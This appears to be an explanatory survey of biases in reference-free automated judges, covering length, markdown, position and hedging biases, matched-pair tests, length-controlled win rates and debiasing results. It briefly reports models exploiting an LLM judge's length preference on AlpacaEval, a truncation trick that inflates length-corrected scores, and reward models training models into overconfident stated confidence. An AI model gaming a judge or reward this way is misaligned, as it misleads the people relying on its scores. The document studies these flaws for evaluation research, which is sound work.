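# Systematic biases of reference-free automated judges and what they reward

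## How a judge scores an output with nothing to compare it to

A reference-free judge is an automated scorer that rates a text, a translation or an image without a correct answer or an original to compare it with. AI developers use these judges to report how good a model is, pick the best of several outputs and train new models. The scores agree with human opinion often enough to be useful, but they also vary with features that have little to do with quality, such as answer length. A model trained on the scores can learn to produce those features.

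Older scoring methods depend on references. BLEU and ROUGE, which score translations and summaries, count the words and phrases that an output shares with a human-written text. Full-reference image metrics such as PSNR and SSIM measure how close a processed image is to its original. These methods suit tasks with one right result. But a request for a travel blog post about Hawaii has many good answers, and most of them share few phrases with any reference written in advance.

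MT-bench is a set of 80 chatbot questions, most of which have no reference answer, so measures of overlap with a reference were no help in grading the answers. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, also considered human ratings too slow and costly to rely on, so they had the language model GPT-4 grade the answers. Its verdicts matched human ones more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans matched each other.

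Sometimes a reference cannot exist, or the available one cannot be trusted. Microscopists who merge many frames into one image have no perfect image to compare it with, so *Multi-Temporal Frames Projection for Dynamic Processes Fusion in Fluorescence Microscopy* (2026) relies on reference-free scores. *Specification-Aware Machine Translation and Evaluation for Purpose Alignment* (2025) compares five types of translation, including the official version that would normally have served as the reference.

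### What each kind of judge receives and returns

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots, prompted to grade answers. It receives the request and either scores one answer or compares two, choosing the better or declaring a tie. Scores usually run from 1 to 5 or from 1 to 10, according to *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024). Comparing every pair of models takes 45 judgments per question for ten models and 4,950 for a hundred. Scoring each answer separately takes only one judgment per model, but Zheng and colleagues warn that these scores can miss small differences and may shift when a different model is the judge. A judge may also contradict itself, giving one answer a 5 and another a 4 but choosing the second when it sees them together, and its choices can run in a circle, with A over B, B over C and C over A, as *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) points out.

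A reward model also receives a request and an answer, but it returns only a number. Developers usually build one by adding a small layer to a language model to convert its last internal state into that number, then training the whole model on human choices between pairs of answers. A newer kind, the generative reward model, writes a critique before its verdict, but the critique does not guarantee sound judgement. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared such critiques with human ones and found that 20 to 30% of correct verdicts came with flawed reasons. With only two options, a model can often pick the right one by luck or by a shortcut.

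For translation, the corresponding tool is the quality estimation metric, which receives only the source text and the translation. CometKiwi is a widely used example. As *An Explainable Approach to Document-level Translation Evaluation with Topic Modeling* (2026) describes it, a multilingual language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network takes both lists, along with their difference and their product, and outputs a score. The network was trained on translations that people had rated.

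No-reference image metrics receive only the image. They differ in how much human opinion went into them:

- NIQE uses none. Its makers measured local brightness patterns in undamaged natural photographs and summarised them by an average μ and a table of variances and covariances Σ. For a new image with measurements f, NIQE returns the distance √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)). A low value is good, and it means that the image is statistically typical of clean photographs.
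- BRISQUE starts from similar statistics but converts them to a score with a formula that its makers fitted to human ratings, as *VCR* (2026), a paper on brightening dark photographs, explains. Here too lower is better.
- MUSIQ is a neural network that examines patches of the image at several resolutions. It learned from a collection of photographs with human ratings, and higher is better.
- Q-Align uses a large model that handles both images and text. It predicts which word a human rater would choose, from "bad" to "excellent", and higher is again better.

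Judges use different scales, so their scores can't be compared directly. On one test set of brightened photographs, for example, the method in *PRIN* (2026) had the best averages in the comparison on both MUSIQ (73.7) and Q-Align (4.12).

### Checking a judge against people

The usual way to validate a judge is to have it and a group of people score the same outputs and then to compare the two orderings. Rank correlation expresses the agreement as a number from −1 (opposite orders) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (identical orders). The common version, Spearman's, takes the difference d between the two ranks of each item and computes 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of items. For five items the denominator is 120. Suppose that people and two invented judges, X and Y, rank five answers as follows:

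| Answer | People | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 1 |

Judge X swaps two neighbouring answers, so its squared differences add up to 2 and its correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Judge Y misplaces only one answer, ranking the worst answer first but keeping A to D in the right order. Its squared differences add up to 20, so its correlation is 0.

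However, a high correlation can hide a serious fault. If the longer answers in the sample are also the better ones, a program that only counted words would have a correlation close to 1, but it would also rate a long, bad answer highly. Finding out what a judge responds to therefore requires a different test.

### Judge bias and the matched-pair test

Judge bias is a systematic change in score caused by a feature that does not change quality by the stated standard. Measuring it requires estimating how the score of the same answer would change if only that feature changed. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) explains why comparing average scores between groups, such as long and short answers, is misleading, using the tone of a text as an example. If the negative texts in a collection also contain more typos, the comparison measures tone and typos together, and it can show a large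 effect of tone on a judge that ignores tone completely. Collecting more data of the same kind does not fix this.

Hence the matched pair. Take the question why bread dough rises, and this answer of 20 words:

> Yeast feeds on sugar in the dough and gives off carbon dioxide. The gas stays trapped, so the dough swells.

Now the same content in 40 words:

The yeast in the dough feeds on sugar and gives off carbon dioxide. The trapped gas makes the dough swell.

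An LLM judge compares two answers and picks the better one, then repeats the comparison with the order reversed, because some judges favour whichever answer comes first. Under the stricter of the two remedies Zheng and colleagues propose, an answer wins only if the judge picks it both times. Any other result is a tie, so a judge that always picked the first answer would produce only ties.

If we repeat this for 100 questions and the longer version wins 48 times, the shorter one wins 20 times and 32 pairs are ties, the bias score is P(prefers longer) − P(prefers shorter) = 0.48 − 0.20 = +0.28. A score of zero means the judge has no overall preference for either length, +1 means the longer answer always wins, and a negative score means the judge favours shorter answers. For judges that give each output a numerical score, the equivalent is the average difference in score within the pairs.

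*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) applies this score to 50 length pairs, in which the short version averages 64 words and the padded one 178. A positive result could mean that the judge is rewarding length itself or that it is mistaking padding for thoroughness. The paper therefore adds 25 control pairs, each comparing a full answer with the same answer cut to about 40% of its length, so that the longer text really is more complete. A judge that relies on length alone favours the longer text in both sets, while one that relies on content favours it only in the control set.

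The weak point of the test is the rewriting, which testers usually leave to a language model. A model asked to change one feature tends to change others too, for instance by correcting typos, and the judge may be responding to those unintended changes. Reber and colleagues address this by rewriting twice. They shorten a long answer, lengthen the short version again, and compare the two rewrites, leaving out the original. Both rewrites contain the unintended changes, so their effect cancels. The cancellation is exact only if those changes are the same in both directions and add to the score independently of the feature under test, which is an idealisation.

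### How a reward model learns a bias

The most common kind of reward model learns from pairs of answers in which a person has marked one as better. It rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for the outcome of paired contests. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the probability that a rater chooses A is

P(A beats B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 1 point gives 73%. Only the difference counts, so adding 100 to every score changes nothing. Training minimises −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the pairs, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives, and this pushes the score of each chosen answer above that of its rejected partner.

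Suppose a model trained under this rule scores an answer by a weighted sum of its features, such as accuracy and length. Let Δ be the amount by which the chosen answer exceeds the rejected one in some feature. Each training step changes that feature's weight in proportion to the average of (1 − σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))) × Δ. All weights start at zero, where σ is one half, so the first step raises the weight of every feature that chosen answers have more of on average, whether that feature is accuracy or length. Later steps can lower the weight on length again, but only to the extent that the model measures accuracy well enough to explain the choices without length.

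Suppose that raters see pairs of equally accurate answers and choose the longer one 60% of the time. The fitted reward for being longer, w, then satisfies σ(w) = 0.6, so w = ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. Ten times as many pairs from the same raters would make this estimate more precise but would not reduce it. If a shorter answer is more accurate by an amount worth 0.30, the longer, less accurate answer still scores higher.

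*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways that training can come to reward such a feature. The paper uses direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on the pairs with the same logistic loss but without a separate reward model. In the first case, the feature itself predicts the winner, as in the calculation above. The second, which the paper calls leakage, can happen even when raters make no mistakes. If people care only about completeness, and complete answers tend to be longer, length gets some of the credit. Both effects depend on where the comparisons come from, not on how many there are.

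A reward model that closely fits the raters' choices can still be biased. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that when raters consistently lean towards familiar formats or concise answers, their choices can fit the Bradley-Terry formula perfectly, and the bias becomes part of the reward. The direction of a bias depends on the raters and the data, as the preference for concise answers illustrates.

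Much of this also applies to the other judges. CometKiwi, BRISQUE and MUSIQ learned to predict human ratings, so any feature that helped the prediction could gain weight, and the language models used as LLM judges have often been trained on human preferences too. NIQE is the exception, because its biases come from the photographs its makers took as normal.

### Reporting, selecting and training

The harm a bias does depends on how the score is used. When the score is only reported, the judge rates existing outputs without changing them. A length bias then favors the wordier of two models, and anyone who knows the size of the bias can correct for it.

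In best-of-N selection, a model produces N answers and a program keeps the one with the highest score. That answer tends to have more of whatever raises the score, including traits that raise it only because the judge is biased. Developers also select training data this way, keeping only the examples that a judge rates best.

In training, the score becomes the proxy reward, the number that training adjusts the model to increase. A feature that the judge gives too much credit can therefore spread to everything the model writes.

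One program can serve in all three roles. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that reward models and evaluation metrics do the same job under different names, and finds that fewer than 10% of the citations in either field go to the other. To show what this separation loses, Gehrmann ran the 2022 version of CometKiwi on a reward-model test that involved picking the better of two similar translations. From English into Chinese, CometKiwi was right 86% of the time, against 80% for GPT-4o, a far larger model. From German into English, it was right 59% of the time, against 71% for GPT-4o.

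A judge's scores become less reliable when the same judge also selected the outputs it is scoring. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) call this metric interference in *Adding Chocolate to Mint*. In one experiment, a model produced 20 candidate English translations of each Chinese sentence, and Prometheus 2, an LLM judge, picked the best. Prometheus 2 rated these translations higher than the model's default output (4.06 versus 3.54), but they scored lower on COMET, a metric that compares a translation with a human one (80.78 versus 81.58), and on a simple count of character sequences shared with the human translation (46.99 versus 49.80). Both of these metrics have faults, so the lower scores don't prove that the translations were worse. But when the researchers used COMET to select translations and checked its scores against human scores, COMET's scores were distorted too.

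A common precaution is to select outputs with one metric and report results with others. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) uses CometKiwi to choose among candidates and reports results on five other metrics. Pombal and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because most neural translation metrics have similar designs and were trained on similar data, so a second metric may well share the first one's biases. New human ratings of the chosen outputs avoid that problem, and the reranking study collected some for English-to-Japanese translation.

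## LLM judges and long or heavily formatted answers

AlpacaEval, a chatbot benchmark launched in 2023, provided an early measurement of how far length can move an LLM judge's scores. It has 805 instructions, chosen to resemble what people typed into an early public chatbot. For each one, the model under test and a fixed baseline model write an answer, and a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo estimates the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The model's win rate is the average of these probabilities.

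In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) prompted models to answer either in as much detail as possible or as concisely as possible without leaving out necessary information. The baseline model, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, has a win rate of 50% against itself by definition. The concise prompt lowered its win rate to 22.9%, and the detailed prompt raised it to 64.3%. Weaker models could also rise in the ranking this way. Claude 2.1 and an older GPT-4 both had win rates just under 16%, but the detailed prompt raised Claude 2.1's to 24.4%.

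AlpacaEval randomised the order of the two answers but did not control for length, because human raters in its data also tended to prefer longer answers. But once developers began competing for places on the leaderboard, they could exploit the judge's preference for length further than would probably have worked with people.

### Length-controlled win rates

Dubois and colleagues wanted to know what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. They fitted a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdicts from the two models, the lengths of their answers and the instruction:

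P(model wins) = σ( (θ_m − θ_b) + φ · tanh(ΔL / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x )

Here σ is the same squeezing function as in the Bradley-Terry formula, m is the tested model, b is the baseline and x is the instruction.

- θ_m − θ_b is the overall difference in strength between the two models.
- φ · tanh(ΔL / s) is the length term. ΔL is the length of the tested model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of that difference. The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1, so extra length counts for less and less. The coefficient φ measures how strongly the verdicts on this model follow length.
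- (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x allows for the fact that some instructions are harder than others. γ_x is the difficulty of the instruction for the baseline, and the ψ values describe how much each model's chances depend on it.

The researchers first fit a joint regression over all the models to estimate γ_x for each instruction. They then fit a separate regression for each model to estimate its other coefficients, so adding a new model to the leaderboard does not change the old scores. Finally, they set the length term to zero, recalculate the probability for every instruction and average the results.

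Suppose a model is weaker than the baseline, with θ_m − θ_b = −0.4, but its answers are one standard deviation longer and φ is 0.6. The length term is 0.6 × tanh(1) ≈ 0.46, so the predicted win rate, ignoring the instruction term, is σ(0.06), or about 51%. Setting the length term to zero lowers it to σ(−0.4), or about 40%. The correction also keeps two useful properties of the original score: a model still gets 50% against itself, and swapping the model and the baseline turns a win rate of 40% into 60%.

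On the real data, the correction narrowed the baseline model's range from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. A version of GPT-4 whose answers were little more than half as long as the baseline's rose 20 places. Open models trained on preference data lost the most, which would fit the suspicion that they had been exploiting the judge's bias toward long answers.

The corrected ranking was also closer to that of Chatbot Arena, where people chat with two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Across 38 models, the rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The improvement had a p-value of 0.07, so chance could explain it. Arena voters may also like long answers, so the closer match suggests only that the judge had favored length more than they did.

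Length control can underrate a model whose longer answers win because they contain more. The regression attributes part of that success to length, and setting the length term to zero removes it. The same method can also be exploited to inflate a score. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where it had done well with an answer about as long as the baseline's. The regression then attributed the defeats to shortness, and the correction raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. A penalty on large values of φ lowered this to 12.2% and hardly changed the scores of ordinary models.

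### Five judges on matched pairs

Prompting for more detail changes an answer's content as well as its length. Soumik's matched pairs come closer to isolating length, since the padded version is supposed to add no new facts. In 2025, Soumik tested five judges on these pairs and on a second set of 50 pairs that present the same content either as plain prose or in markdown, the notation chatbots use for headings, bullet points and bold type. Each judge saw every markdown pair in both orders.

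The table gives the results with a plain prompt. A positive bias score means the judge preferred the longer or the markdown version, and the "complete answer" column shows how often it chose the full answer in the 25 control pairs.

| Judge | Length bias | Complete answer chosen | Markdown bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 88% | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% | +0.72 |
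| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 96% | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 100% | +0.68 |

The judges did not even agree on whether they preferred longer or shorter answers. The "expanded" text was shorter in 16 of the 50 pairs, so the corrected scores count which text was really longer. A list of main claims in Soumik's paper is out of date and still describes all five judges as preferring concise answers. With 50 pairs, the margin of error on a score can reach ±0.28. Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro are clearly above zero, but Claude's −0.12 amounts to six pairs and could easily be chance.

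The preference for markdown was larger than the preference for length in every judge except Llama. Claude did not favour padded answers but strongly favoured the same content with headings and bullet points, so a length test alone would have missed this bias.

Formatting bias is easy to confuse with length bias because formatted answers are often longer. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) limit this problem by building their formatting bias tests only from pairs in which the worse answer is at most twice as long as the better one. They then have a language model add formatting to the worse answer and remove it from the better one.

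### Whether the longer or formatted answer is really better

Headings and bullet points may help readers, which would justify rewarding them. To test this, Soumik and a second annotator compared the answers in 30 of the markdown pairs and chose the one they would rather read and use. They saw the formatting as a reader would, in random order, and picked markdown 57% of the time. On the same pairs, four of the judges picked it much more often: Gemini 2.5 Pro 97% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 90%, Claude 83% and Llama 73%. GPT-4o, at 53%, was close to the humans.

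Llama's figure looks moderate only because it declared so many ties. It chose prose in just one of the 30 pairs.

Two annotators can't represent readers in general, and these two chose markdown at different rates (63% and 50%) and agreed on only 53% of the pairs. But if readers in general are as divided as these two, a judge that picks markdown 97% of the time isn't reproducing human opinion, even if formatting has some value.

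The objection is stronger for technical questions. On mathematics and reasoning, Claude and Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred markdown every time, a score of +1.00. On creative writing, their scores were 0.00 and +0.25, and GPT-4o preferred prose (−0.45). Each figure is based on only ten questions. Soumik accepts that the judges may be responding to a real advantage in technical answers, where a list or a code block can make the steps easier to follow. The human results are not broken down by topic, so it is unclear how much of the +1.00 is excessive.

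For length, the control pairs partly answer the objection. All five judges usually picked the more complete answer, so a general dislike of long text can't explain why Claude doesn't favour padding. But only the padded pairs test for a preference for length itself, and no human annotator rated those. A language model wrote the padding after being told to elaborate without adding facts, and some readers may find such elaboration helpful. Llama's +0.44 therefore shows that it prefers padded answers, but the idea that people would prefer them less is plausible and untested here.

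### What debiasing changed

Soumik compared nine ways of running a judge, counting the plain prompt as one of them. The others were:

- asking in both orders and declaring a tie if the verdicts differ
- asking the same model three times and taking the majority verdict
- using a panel of models from different companies
- adding a scoring rubric
- asking for step-by-step reasoning
- supplying a reference answer
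- two combinations of these methods

The cheaper combination asks for rubric scores and reasoning in one prompt, and runs that prompt with the answers in both orders. It produced the largest gains in agreement with human verdicts on 400 comparisons from MT-bench. The table shows those gains and the change in length bias.

| Judge | Agreement with people, plain prompt | Agreement, combined method | Length bias, plain prompt | Length bias, combined method |
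|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 69.5% | −0.12 | +0.14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 71.0% | +0.24 | +0.36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 69.5% | +0.44 | +0.56 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 65.7% | −0.04 | +0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 65.5% | +0.40 | +0.32 |

The gains for Claude and Gemini 2.5 Flash are too large to attribute to chance, even after accounting for multiple comparisons. Flash reached the highest agreement of any configuration and cost about a tenth of a cent per comparison, roughly one fifteenth of the cost of Claude with the same method. For GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the changes are too small to detect with a sample of 400.

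In the last two columns, four of the five judges favoured longer answers more under the combined debiasing method than under the plain prompt, including the three whose agreement with people improved most. Perhaps the people who rated MT-bench also preferred longer answers, in which case a stronger preference for length would bring a judge closer to them. The length samples are small, so part of the pattern may be noise. Either way, higher agreement with people is not evidence that a particular bias has shrunk.

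The combined method also did little to reduce the markdown bias. Claude's score rose slightly, from +0.68 to +0.73. Step-by-step reasoning alone worked better, lowering Claude's score to +0.49 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from +0.76 to +0.60. As a more direct remedy, Soumik recommends giving all answers the same formatting before judging or telling the judge to ignore formatting.

The right method also depends on the material. In each LLMBar comparison, one answer is clearly better and the other has superficial appeal. Asking in both orders made all five judges less accurate on this set, with GPT-4o's accuracy falling from 73.4% to 62.3%. When the two verdicts differ, one of them is right, and the tie rule discards it. Step-by-step reasoning, by contrast, raised Claude's accuracy from 74.0% to 87.0%.

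### Judges that reason first

Many newer models can write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) measured how this affects a judge by switching the reasoning mode of Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, on and off. They took pairs with a verifiably right and a wrong answer and had another model pad the wrong one. Reasoning raised the judge's consistency under this change from 73.9% to 83.5%, and from 59.5% to 71.9% on the hardest chat questions. It also made the judge more consistent when the two answers swapped places (91.3% against 83.4%). In most tests, reasoning less than doubled the computation.

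This seems to conflict with Soumik's results, where asking GPT-4o to reason step by step moved its length bias from −0.04 to +0.26. A likely explanation is that the padded answer in the Qwen test is wrong, so a judge can find the mistake by reasoning carefully, while Soumik's pairs differ only in padding. Reasoning may help a judge reject a long wrong answer without changing its preference for length when both answers are right.

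Yang, Bao and colleagues gave eight older judges a harsher test in *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge*. For each school mathematics problem, the judge chose between the correct final answer with no working, which averaged 2 tokens (words or pieces of words), and a wrong solution, which averaged 139. In 31.3% of cases, a judge that had chosen correctly when both options included working now chose the wrong one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still right 76.0% of the time, but Llama 3.1 8B only 20.2%.

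These figures don't measure length bias alone. Removing the working shortens an answer but also removes evidence, and a judge that can't solve the problem itself has little else to go on. Zhou and colleagues separate such errors, which come from a lack of knowledge or reasoning ability, from biases, but the test by Yang and colleagues mixes the two.

One remedy is a second model that writes an analysis of whether the judge's verdict looks biased and, if so, asks the judge to reconsider. With an 8-billion-parameter version of this detector, GPT-4o's accuracy in one test rose from 71.6% to 91.2%, and Llama 3.1 8B's from 20.2% to 92.0%.

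The researchers also trained a detector on yes-or-no labels alone, without the written analysis. It did well on the original test, but its accuracy fell to zero on a new set they built in which the longer answer was always correct. It had apparently learned to prefer shorter answers, the reverse of the usual length bias. The detector trained on written analyses still worked on the new set.

### Judges of images with text

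A judge rating an answer about a picture can also err by scoring the wording and ignoring the picture. In *MM-JudgeBias*, Lee, Park and Im (2026) gave 26 such judges an image, a question and an answer to score out of 10, then replaced parts of the input. They measured the drop in score as a share of the largest possible drop, so 0 means no drop and 1 means the score fell to the minimum.

When a black rectangle replaced the image, Gemini 3 Pro's scores fell by 0.91 on this scale, but GPT-5.1's fell by only 0.19. With the question removed too, GPT-5.1's scores fell by a total of only 0.20, equivalent to lowering a 9 to about 7.4. Such a judge must be relying largely on how the answer reads, which would make it vulnerable to polished wording in general.

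Reasoning usually helped. Averaged over the nine tests in the study, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.858 with reasoning and 0.815 without. But in the open Qwen3-VL family, the 8-billion-parameter reasoning model did worse than its counterpart without reasoning (0.655 against 0.738). The study doesn't vary the length or markdown of the answers, so it can't show whether these judges share text judges' preferences.

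### Judges of 2026

Newer measurements disagree about how much length still matters. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, including models released as late as March 2026. The correlation between the difference in length of two MT-bench answers and the judge's verdict was below 0.011 for every judge, which is practically zero.

All five of Soumik's judges are among the 21. Llama 3.3 has a length bias of +0.44 on matched pairs but a correlation of 0.001 here. The two results can differ because MT-bench answers vary in quality as well as length. If the longer answers happen to be slightly worse, the correlation can hide a judge's preference for length. The matched pairs are therefore better evidence about length itself, though there are few of them. Norman and colleagues also used a single prompt and switched off built-in reasoning, and they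 warn against concluding that length bias is gone.

In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested judges current in October 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each question had two correct answers, one clearer than the other. In one example, the clear answer works out the price of a pen in three plain sentences, and the other reaches the same result in slang, ending with "it's like the pen's a dollar, dude". GPT-4 Turbo then padded one of the two answers with redundant phrases.

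Earlier tests padded only the worse answer, which catches a judge that rewards padding but misses one that penalises it. A judge that penalises padding may even look more accurate on such a test. Lukassen and colleagues therefore padded the better answer as well, and all five of the 2026 LLM judges failed. Each one switched its verdict to the worse answer in more than 5 of 100 cases, not counting the changes that occur when the same prompt is sent twice. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older judge in the same study, rewarded padding.

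The tests by Jayarao and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues lengthened only the wrong answer or shortened only the right one, so they could not have detected this newer bias against long answers. Some of the robustness these researchers attribute to better judges might come from that bias.

Judges that penalise padding may be biased, since their instructions were to ignore length. But the better answer was better only because it was clearer, and redundant phrases make an answer less clear, so some of the changed verdicts may have been fair. Deciding which ones would require human ratings of the padded pairs, which the study doesn't have. The study also didn't test formatting, so it doesn't show whether these models still have the strong preference for markdown seen in 2025.

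Position bias, the tendency to favour an answer because of its place in the prompt, has declined more clearly. Beyond the changes expected by chance, swapping the order of the answers changed at most 6 in 100 verdicts by the 2026 LLM judges, compared with 37 and 21 for two judges from 2024. The bias still varies between models. Norman and colleagues measured how far the first answer's share of wins differed from one half, and found a difference of 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.125 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. The Qwen model gave nearly identical verdicts when asked again, so repeating the question would not have revealed its bias.

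Cheaper judges may bring position bias back. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer and write no text. At the median, the 2026 LLM judges cost 37 times as much. All eight models had a position bias, and swapping the order of the answers changed up to 24% of their verdicts. Asking about the answers in both orders and averaging the two probabilities removes this bias, and the second question costs very little.

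## LLM judges and expressions of uncertainty

When researchers add a hedge to an answer and leave the rest unchanged, most LLM judges lower its score, even if the answer is right. Their reputation for rewarding hedged answers is more accurate in safety and medical grading, where some judges reward a refusal to answer, or merely the wording of one.

The evidence differs for hedged answers ("I'm not sure, but it's 53"), refusals to commit to any answer, and full answers with added caveats, such as advice to see a doctor.

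### Hedges on right and wrong answers

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced an early test, the EMBER benchmark. GPT-4o inserted phrases such as "I'm not sure" or "very confidently" into existing answers, and people checked the edits. In one part, five LLM judges used reference answers to mark 2,000 answers to factual questions as correct or incorrect. In the other, they chose between a right and a wrong answer to each of 823 instructions, without a reference.

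The table shows how hedging changed the verdicts. The first two columns of results cover the factual answers that GPT-4 wrote. In the last column, only the right answer in each pair has an added hedge.

| Judge | Right answers accepted, plain → hedged | Wrong answers accepted, plain → hedged | Right answer chosen from the pair, plain → hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% → 47.8% | 53.2% → 12.8% | 77.0% → 46.8% |
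| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% → 77.4% | 14.7% → 10.2% | 77.3% → 58.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% → 91.8% | 32.1% → 23.8% | 88.5% → 72.0% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% → 73.7% | 17.9% → 11.4% | 93.3% → 88.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% → 88.5% | 8.3% → 11.5% | 92.9% → 86.3% |

A bias against hedging can be mistaken for good judgement when the hedged answers are wrong, because the judge is right to reject them. Llama 3 8B rejected far more wrong answers when they were hedged, but it also rejected about half of the correct hedged answers. GPT-4 Turbo was the exception on factual questions, where it accepted slightly more answers when they were hedged, but it still penalised hedging when comparing pairs of answers.

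These judges preferred plain statements to ones that commented on their own certainty, even when the comment expressed strong confidence. GPT-4o chose the right answer 90.9% of the time when that answer contained a phrase like "very confidently", compared with 93.3% when both answers were plain.

The penalty for hedging was large enough to reverse a ranking. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, GPT-4o beat GPT-3.5 Turbo in 58.6% of comparisons. Adding hedges to GPT-4o's answers cut its win rate to 22.8%.

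### Reward models and stated confidence

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, found a similar bias in reward models. They compared two copies of each answer, one with a high confidence score (7 to 10) and one with a low score (0 to 3). The reward models consistently preferred the copy with the high score, whether people had chosen or rejected the answer.

This could explain why language models state higher confidence after training against a reward model, which the researchers also observed. A penalty on answer length can make a model overconfident too. One of their remedies was to train the reward model further, so that it gave higher scores to high confidence on chosen answers and to low confidence on rejected ones. On school mathematics, the gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 6.44 percentage points smaller for a Llama 3 8B model trained with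 the corrected rewards than for one trained with ordinary rewards, and its accuracy was 2.73 points higher.

The bias has persisted in newer reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five, including the top scorer on a standard benchmark. They took questions with known answers and compared answers that began "The answer is…" with answers that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is…". By their standard, a plain right answer should score highest, followed by a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer and, last, a plain wrong answer.

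All five models often broke this order. When the right answer was hedged and the wrong one was plain, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 points. Hedging a wrong answer should have raised its score but usually lowered it. The exception was the AllenAI model, which preferred the hedged wrong answer 62.6% of the time on one of the four question sets.

| Reward model | Accuracy lost when the right answer is hedged, before → after correction | Hedged wrong answer preferred to the same answer plain, before → after |
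|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 9.4 → −3.6 points | 37.6% → 48.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 → −1.5 points | 2.9% → 82.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 → 1.8 points | 6.1% → 69.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 → 0.5 points | 28.3% → 80.4% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 → 0.8 points | 2.4% → 47.1% |

The accuracy losses are averages over all four question sets. The last column comes from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects.

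The correction adjusts the reward model's last internal state, a list of numbers h, without retraining the model. The researchers averaged h over hedged answers and over plain ones, then scaled the difference between the two averages to length 1 to get the "hedging direction" p. They then replaced h with h − (p·h)p, which removes the part of h that lies along p. This hardly changed the models' average accuracy on a general benchmark.

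The correction also made the preference for plain answers depend more on whether the reward model could answer the question correctly. Before the correction, Skywork-Qwen-8B preferred the plain version of the right answer to the hedged one 99.8% of the time on MMLU questions it could answer and 98.7% of the time on questions it got wrong. Afterwards, the figures were 69.6% and 49.7%.

Correcting a reward model too strongly can destroy useful information. In a separate test, Fein and colleagues had each reward model choose a label of "low", "medium" or "high" confidence for its preferred answer, and measured the rank correlation between the label and whether the answer was right. Removing the directions for these labels raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B. Correcting at half strength left Skywork-Llama-8B's correlation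 unchanged.

### Whether people penalise hedges too

EMBER had nine people grade 100 of the factual answers, with different people seeing the plain, confident and hedged versions. The graders were 87.3% accurate on plain answers and 87.0% on hedged ones, which suggests that the LLM judges aren't just copying a human tendency to mark down hedged answers. However, the graders had a reference answer to check against, so they had little reason to consider the wording.

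People who can't check an answer rely much more on its wording. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), they relied on answers beginning "I am certain it's" 96% of the time, "I'm fairly confident it's" 72% of the time, and "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time. Raters who can't check answers may therefore train a reward model to favour confident wording.

Such reliance is useful if the hedges are in the right places. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) measured how often people accepted an AI partner's contributions to a joint task. When the researchers hedged all the wrong contributions and none of the right ones, acceptance of the wrong ones fell from 59% to 34%, with no significant change for the right ones. When the hedges followed the AI's own uncertainty, a less reliable guide, acceptance of the right contributions that it hedged by mistake fell from 87% to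 49%. There was no significant overall effect in that condition, but people, like LLM judges, seem to sometimes penalize correct contributions for being hedged.

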